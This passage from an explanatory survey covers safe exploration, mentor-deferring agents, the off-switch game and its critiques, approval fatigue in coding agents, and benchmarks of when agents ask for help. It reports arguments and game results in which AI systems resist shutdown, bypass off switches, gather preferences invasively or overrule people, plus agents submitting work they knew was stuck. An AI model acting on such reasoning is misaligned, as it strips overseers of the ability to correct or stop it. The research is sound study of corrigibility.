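The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so even a strict requirement made exploration more productive here. Among the cautious rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more, so the designer still has to decide how much losing a rover matters. Requiring a 100 percent chance of staying safe was impossible to meet. A rover that checked the 98 percent requirement against the average model did as badly as the one with no requirement.

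### Growing a safe set

The problem is simpler when a trial doesn't move the agent anywhere, as when a doctor adjusts a medical device. The only question is then which settings are safe to try. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt for such cases. It needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe, a minimum acceptable score, and a limit on how quickly the score can change between similar settings. It then repeats these steps:

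1. Use the results so far to calculate a range of plausible scores for each setting.
2. Add a setting to the safe set if a nearby safe setting scores well enough that, even with the fastest possible drop between the two, the new one stays above the minimum.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best, and those whose results might allow the set to grow.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest range of plausible scores, and record the result.

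For example, suppose the minimum safe score is 2, the score can change by at most 1 per unit of current, and the doctor knows that a current of 5 is safe. A few trials show that the score at 5 is almost certainly at least 3.5. It can't fall below 2 within 1.5 units, so every current from 3.5 to 6.5 is safe to try. If trials at 6.5 then show a score of at least 4, the safe set extends to 8.5. If they show only that the score is at least 2, the set doesn't grow in that direction.

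A SafeOpt trial therefore gathers information about both how good a setting is and which other settings the agent may test next. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability as high as the designer chooses, every trial is safe and the algorithm gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the score is smooth. If the score can drop faster than the doctor believes, step 2 may approve a harmful setting.

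SafeOpt may never reach the best setting overall. If a current of 12 would work best, but currents between 9 and 11 are painful, SafeOpt will stop before 9 and never test 12. No algorithm that relies only on the same smoothness assumption could show that 12 is safe by testing only currents below 9.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad settings are often painful. A standard algorithm without a safety requirement soon chose settings that scored below the required minimum, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. They also used SafeOpt to recommend films to a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*. It began with *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, and its first four suggestions all scored above the minimum, while the standard algorithm's fourth suggestion scored below it.

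*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines a growing safe set with the requirement that the agent can return. The method applies to environments with finitely many states and no randomness in how the agent moves. Its main test is again a rover on an unknown map.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent without a safe starting point can ask a mentor, a person or trusted system that can say what to do in the present situation. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting the mentor choose its action. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs.

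Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. It estimates how much those beliefs would change if it watched the mentor act for $m$ steps, and it hands over control with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. The fractions in front add up to 1, so $\beta$ is a valid probability. Including estimates from recent steps keeps $\beta$ high long enough to give the mentor a chance to finish a useful sequence of actions.

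Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ falls to zero and that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only finite information. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount from the mentor, it would keep asking, and the information it gained would eventually exceed that limit. Other agents explore by seeking whatever will teach them most, but Mentee learns only from what the mentor would do anyway.

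An experiment placed Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

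A mentor can make exploration safe without being able to list the dangers. A pilot who has never thought about some disastrous combination of controls will still avoid it by flying normally. But Mentee's guarantee doesn't cover the steps where Mentee chooses its own actions. If it generalizes badly, it may enter a trap that it mistakes for a reward.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address this weakness. Their agent is a version of AIXI whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Suppose $L$ is 99 and the agent has settled into a routine with a reward of 0.9. An untested scheme might give a reward of 1 forever, or −99 forever. If the agent assigns a 1 percent chance to the bad outcome, the scheme's expected reward is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so the agent keeps to its routine. It would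 do the same for any chance above 0.1 percent. The agent is wary of anything sufficiently new, so it doesn't need a description of the danger.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random times, with decreasing frequency, to learn what the mentors know. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps and $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. They also prove that if a sufficiently short program can recognize an event, the agent's own policy won't trigger it until a mentor has. The agent could still be the first to trigger a harmful event that takes a long program to recognize.

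The random handovers take a lot of the mentors' time. Under the theorem's schedule, the agent begins a handover at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the handover lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, after a million steps the agent would have a 1 percent chance per step of starting a 230-step handover, so mentors would still be in control about 70 percent of the time. After a trillion steps, that would fall to roughly 4 percent. The agent is also an idealization, since no computer can run AIXI exactly.

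### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Mentee and the Golden Handcuffs agent both need to update beliefs about a vast set of possible environments. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* by having the agent compare its situation with earlier ones. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who tells it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. A robot that crosses the road safely 99.9 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of making 5,000 crossings without an accident. The agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, therefore has to shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps grows, whereas ordinary learning theory only requires the average risk per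 step to shrink over time.

The agent never observes these probabilities. A robot that crosses safely doesn't learn whether it had a 99 or a 60 percent chance of doing so.

Plaut and colleagues begin with a negative result. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out the correct action in another. If the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of sections, it will never ask about most of them. It has to guess in those sections, and it will often be wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over many steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

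The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

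$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Using advice from a similar situation changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, those two spots have to be far apart under the distance measure. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it needs to measure how close its present situation is to earlier ones.

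The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues uses this algorithm, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance that still counts as familiar:

1. Observe the present state.
2. Get a proposed action from an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do.
3. Among the stored states in which the mentor chose that same action, find the nearest one.
4. If it is more than $\varepsilon$ away, ask the mentor, follow the answer, and store the state with the answer.
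5. Otherwise, take the proposed action. Occasionally ask the mentor anyway, to train the learning algorithm.

The third step compares the present state only with states where the mentor chose the proposed action. Suppose a delivery robot is at a kerb similar to many it has seen before, where its operator always told it to wait. If the learning algorithm now proposes to cross, the robot will ask the operator what to do, even though the kerb is familiar.

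The learning algorithm keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the familiarity check keeps the extra risk from each one below $L\varepsilon$. For example, if $L$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, then 20 wrong actions add at most 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

The 2024 paper showed only how to avoid catastrophe, not whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions have permanent effects. The 2025 paper proves that it can. It defines the agent's *regret* as the mentor's expected reward, if the mentor had acted alone from the same starting point, minus the agent's expected reward. If the agent makes an irreversible mistake that the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward counts as regret even if the agent does the best it can afterward.

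The proof relies on the agent never observing its risks or rewards. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the safety result holds for every permitted definition at once, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would probably not have gone". This means the agent must visit nearly the same states as the mentor and act in nearly the same way, so it earns nearly the same reward.

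Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, so the agent's average regret and its rate of asking both fall towards zero. Plaut and colleagues believe they are the first to prove this for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, faces an unlimited range of situations and cannot start over.

### The price of the guarantee

If a state is described by $n$ numbers, the bounds on regret and questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The exponent is always below 1 but approaches it quickly, because the agent may need an answer in every small region of the state space, and the number of regions multiplies with each dimension. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on questions works out as follows:

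| Numbers describing a state | Questions per 100 steps, over a million steps | Steps needed to reach 10 per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 10 | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 53 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93 | $10^{202}$ |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. But for inputs as detailed as camera images, the guarantee would hold even if the agent asked at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of questions, since their agent starts with no knowledge.

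The agent also needs to measure distances between states perfectly and observe each state fully. A robot with a frozen camera can't do either, and might cross without asking. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover degraded inputs unless something else detects them first.

The mentor also has to be available at every step. One operator may be able to supervise 20 delivery robots on an ordinary day, but the first snowfall of the winter is unfamiliar to all 20, so they may all need help at once. The algorithm has the agent follow every answer the mentor gives, which leaves open whether an agent with its own estimate of the situation would have reason to.

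In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and that the reward from acting changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

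In this setting, even the first attempt can have an infinite expected loss if the agent acts without checking its distance from the familiar situation. Suppose the loss is proportional to this distance, which is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average distance and the expected loss are both infinite.

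Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only in a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where experience hasn't shown that acting is harmful. If inputs keep coming from the same distribution, its average regret falls towards zero, although this again takes much longer in high dimensions. If every input is very far from anything familiar, no algorithm can learn safely, and the agent should always abstain. A delivery robot built this way could gradually progress from dry pavements to damp ones, but in a sudden blizzard it would have to stay at the kerb and would learn nothing about driving in snow.

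## When does an uncertain agent have reason to ask a person and accept the answer?

Mentee and the agents that Plaut and colleagues designed follow a mentor's answer because their algorithms require it. An agent that maximizes expected utility will follow an answer only if it expects to do better that way than by acting on its own estimate. *Deference*, which matters most when the answer is an order to stop, means following a person's answer even when it conflicts with the agent's own estimate.

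Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this choice to a game between one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, and it has three options:

- act at once, which gives $U$
- switch itself off, which gives 0
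- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, for $U$, or switches the robot off, for 0

Acting at once covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the off switch. A rational person allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting gives the larger of $U$ and 0. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

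This is a value of information, and it is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure which. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even without a rule telling it to.

The result depends on the person's choice being connected to $U$. Lightning that might switch the robot off has no such connection, so waiting for it would be worth only a fraction of $E[U]$, which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off. The robot therefore has reason to protect itself from lightning, but no reason to stop a rational owner from switching it off.

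### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so without help the robot should switch itself off. Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e$$

This is better than switching off until $e$ reaches about 0.43. The robot should consult even a very unreliable person.

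If $U$ is instead +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11$e$. The robot stops asking once $e$ passes about 0.18. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

| Probability that the action is good | Gain from asking someone who never errs | Error rate at which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 2 | 18% |
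| 99% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain the action is good has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake, and sometimes its owner would not want it to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

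A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

In this formula $e$ is the mathematical constant, and a larger $\beta$ means a noisier person. With $\beta = 5$, the person allows 88 percent of the +10 actions but only about 2 percent of the −20 ones. For the robot that is 90 percent confident, waiting is worth 7.9, so it asks. With $\beta = 10$, waiting is worth 6.3, and it acts without asking. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

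$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices follow $U$ closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

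Making the robot extremely uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful, because the robot can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of available actions.

### Listening without obeying

When the robot stops deferring, it hasn't stopped valuing information. Take the robot that is 90 percent confident, and a person who errs a quarter of the time. Deferring is worth 9 − 2.75 = 6.25, which is less than 7. If the robot asks anyway and hears "no", Bayes' rule lowers its confidence only to 75 percent:

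$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.75$$

Acting then still has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, so the robot would overrule the person. In this game, the robot stops deferring at exactly the error rate at which it would start ignoring a "no".

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the comparison with Good's theorem. Free information can't hurt an agent that can ignore it, but an agent that defers gives up that option. In Neth's example, an assistant thinks an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable user has an expected value of 40.5. Because asking gains so little, the assistant stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 percent, and the user might mumble,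 lie or misjudge their own wishes more often than that.

The assistant may well be right to book, because if its probabilities are sound, most refusals from an unreliable user are mistakes. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Once people can err, whether the agent obeys depends on its prior probabilities for what people prefer, and Neth sees no reason to think a good prior is easier to write down than a good reward function. Neth also points out that Good's theorem fails for agents with some of the cautious attitudes to risk discussed earlier, so these agents might decline even to listen.

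### Fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of this approach, argues that this reason to defer is temporary. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the objection with an AI that has three theories of what people want. The AI is acting on the first when its programmers move towards the off switch. It concludes that the first theory is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

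Suppose an outcome designed for the true theory is worth 100, one designed for the wrong theory is worth nothing, and people acting without the AI would achieve 70. If the AI pursues a half-and-half compromise, the expected value is 50. If it shuts down, the expected value is 70, so shutting down is better, even though people are less capable than the AI.

The AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is true, and then act on that theory. If it expects to identify the right one 95 percent of the time, this plan is worth 95. The value of information, which was a reason to accept shutdown, is now a reason to resist it, because an AI that is off can't learn or use what it has learned.

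Letting people decide is only one way for the AI to find out what they want. Reading their messages or watching them constantly might be quicker, and the AI has no reason to prefer less invasive methods unless its objective already gives weight to people's objections. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Yudkowsky says that the AI does best to extract the information from people and then act alone, and that "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down."

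Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information about the person's wishes may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) trace the problem to the original game's single round. With more rounds, a shutdown deprives the robot of every later chance to learn and act.

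Arbital considers making the AI believe that it can't learn the truth by observing people. But the AI agreed to shut down only because it expected people to act on the true theory, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence about which theory is true. If some uncertainty remains permanently, the AI averages over it and behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

Watching people can leave an agent uncertain about their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent that learns from ordinary behaviour can't become certain of a goal when the action it sees would also be best under another goal. For example, a delivery robot thinks a customer is equally likely to want parcels left only at the front door or at either door. The customer sends it to the front. That order is certain under the first goal and has a probability of one half under the second, so the robot becomes two-thirds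 sure of the first. If both goals had the same single best order, the robot would learn nothing from it, however often the customer repeated it. A direct question could reveal the goal, which gives the robot a reason to ask but no reason to defer once it has the answer.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The examples so far assumed that the agent's probabilities were reasonable. Suppose instead that a programming mistake makes the agent 99 percent sure that an action is good when the correct probability is 0.6, as before. If the person errs 5 percent of the time, the agent values acting at 9.7 and waiting for the person's answer at 9.4, so it acts. At the correct probability, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 5.3. The mistake has stopped the agent from asking the person, who could have corrected it.

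*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of games built around such errors. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's games, one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function. In half of all games, this error would make the robot count a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty robot therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative whatever the person orders.

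An off switch that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers instead make shutdown automatic, the person can order the safe action, worth 1, and switch off any robot that disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But when Carey adds a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it.

Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is too high, a working robot switches itself off to collect it. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have gained by continuing, even the smallest advantage to avoiding the switch will make the robot avoid it.

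Carey also considers a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues. The robot starts by following orders and then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on. This works only if the robot perceives the orders correctly. A robot that can't tell a good action from a similar bad one will find that it predicted every order perfectly, pass the check, and then repeat the bad action indefinitely.

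Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, which would work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions were all wrong. Carey thinks such a system could probably exist within the CIRL framework. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module.

Supporters of assistance games, in which an AI serves preferences that only a person knows, have several replies. Freedman and Gleave say that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, but some are more fragile than others. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, told Astral Codex Ten that a rule for learning human values is real progress over writing the values down. He compares it to proving that a square-root algorithm is correct, instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also argues that an AI that starts with a weak prior and learns gradually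 would still let people switch it off.

Yudkowsky accepts that the right learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. A fully informed AI with the right rule would do what people want, so an off switch would hardly matter. The dispute is over what happens if designers choose the wrong rule, because the AI may then lose its reason to obey in exactly the cases where people most need the switch. Uncertainty about preferences therefore gives an agent good reason to ask about the gaps its designers foresaw, but it is a poor substitute for a switch that works when the designers were mistaken.

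### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and find that an agent can have reason not to ask even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program gives these payoffs:

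| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and so agrees only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This average is the highest the two can reach without another way to communicate, but the user can never stop legacy code, even on a computer where it will fail.

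If the assistant could report which code it has, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when an assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss. A good question therefore includes the facts the person needs to answer it. Partial improvements in information or communication can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, this happens when the user sees the full version number instead of just the first digit, although the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. It can also happen when the assistant is able to send a slightly richer message.

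None of these assistants works against its user, and skipping the question raises the payoff that the assistant and user share. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may omit some of what people care about, perhaps including the ability to stop the machine. They assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes deference a goal of its own. Its agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task last. The paper proves that this agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game, but the agent sometimes has to accept a lower task reward. In the file example, always asking without describing the code would give 1 instead of 1.75.

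### The cost of a person's attention

All of these calculations change when asking reduces the payoff. If each answer reduces it by 0.5, the robot choosing between +10 and −20 should stop asking even a perfect person once it is more than 97.5 percent sure. The reduction includes the agent's delay, the person's time, and the effect of one question on how carefully the person answers the next.

Coding agents show this effect clearly because they can ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

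That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of it. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

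Suppose a coding agent faces the earlier choice, where acting carries a 10 percent chance of a loss of 20. If a reviewer catches every bad action and never blocks a good one, asking is worth 2. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of bad actions early in the session, asking is worth 0.27, and if that rate later falls to 5 percent, asking is worth 0.1. If each interruption subtracts 0.2, the agent should ask early in the session and stop later. An agent that weighs each question separately will miss that asking easy questions makes the reviewer less likely to catch bad actions when harder questions follow.

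The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Tiredness may also explain some of the decline. But some real users go beyond approving requests without looking and turn them off, which leaves the agent with nobody to ask. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or have told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

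People do respond to other kinds of questions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans may need correction more often than single commands, but they also give people more to judge and interrupt them less often. For single commands, Anthropic now uses an automated classifier by default on most individual and team subscriptions. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. These are Anthropic's own results for its own product, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

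People's attention can also run out when too many agents ask at once, as the delivery robots might in the winter's first snowfall. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

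Requests that are sensible individually may cause long waits when many agents ask the same person at once. Suppose one person supervises 20 cars and takes a minute over each answer. If every car asks once an hour at random, the person is busy a third of the time and most cars get a quick reply. If a power cut makes all 20 ask together, the last car waits 20 minutes. In the off-switch game, a robot that does nothing gets a payoff of 0, but a car waiting in a junction may be blocking an ambulance. Before asking, each car should therefore consider the likely wait, which depends on how many others are asking.

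Waymo said that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployments and that they worked well in smaller outages. Its fix was to send the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. One outage report can replace thousands of separate requests to people, although it doesn't show whether an approaching driver will stop.

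## Do today's AI agents ask and check when they should?

An agent can wear people out by asking too many questions, or ask too few and act on guesses. To tell which mistake an agent is making, evaluators need to know what it didn't know, whether that mattered, and what it did with the answers, because the number of questions alone isn't enough to judge by.

### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic can follow Claude Code through whole sessions of real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares tasks of different difficulty across 500,000 interactive sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These were its most common reasons for stopping:

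| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only some of these stops gather information. If Claude Code asks the user to choose between two approaches and follows the choice, the answer has changed a decision. Getting a password from the user only removes an obstacle, and asking for approval may simply hand the decision to the user.

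An agent that tracked its own uncertainty would ask more on harder tasks, but an agent that paused at random intervals could too, because harder tasks take longer. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting, may affect the figures.

When users interrupted Claude Code, their most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or correct something. Claude Code could presumably have asked for some of that context, but the totals don't show how much. Claude itself judged each task's complexity and the reason for each stop. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not read the sessions to check its judgments. The data cover one product, used overwhelmingly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026.

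### Noticing that something is missing

Researchers can judge an agent's questions more directly if they hide the information themselves. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming tasks, for a total of 1,131. Half the tasks were repairs to large codebases and half were database queries. Each gap was a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction. One query, for example, has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the task doesn't define "quick".

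The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, which is a language model with a list of the gaps. If a question targets one of them, the colleague supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking but could usually solve once they had every detail. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

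| Model | Queries, all details given | Queries, has to ask | Repairs, all details given | Repairs, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These results understate how well the agents asked questions, because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 14 percent of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in the database queries, while GPT-5.3-Codex found 14 percent. On the repairs, no model found more than 36 percent.

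An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also count wasted questions. *Recall* is the share of gaps the agent finds, and *precision* is the share of its questions that hit a gap. Their main score combines the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80 percent recall and 8 percent precision, so it scores only 14.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on queries, at 57.5 percent, and the worst on repairs, at 29.9 percent. About three quarters of its questions on repairs did not identify a gap.

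The agents had to explore the database before they could ask good questions. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written task and the simulated colleague but no access to the database, it found 11 percent of the gaps in the queries, compared with 61 percent when it had access. An agent that hasn't seen the database doesn't know, for example, that there are seven rating columns, so it can't ask which one to use.

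Agents do much better when the gap is visible in the instruction. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made small programming exercises ambiguous and scripted the user's replies. The best of eleven coding agents, all from 2025 or earlier, cleared up 95 percent of the missing requirements by the end of the conversation. Writing a question therefore seems easier than noticing what is missing. In the IdeaAmbig test, too, models asked good questions once they knew what was missing.

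A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts in HiL-Bench by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, and giving them the option to ask barely changed this, because they rarely noticed that they were missing information. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway in 45 percent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures. Better calibration would therefore help the GPT models more than Claude, which in these cases had already recognized that it was stuck and could have asked.

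All four models date from early 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2. The exact percentages are therefore out of date, but newer models have shown related problems in later tests.

### Asking about what matters

A question about missing information is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell such questions from useful ones. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses to shifts. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator knows that day's missing facts but answers only questions about particular objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" doesn't help.

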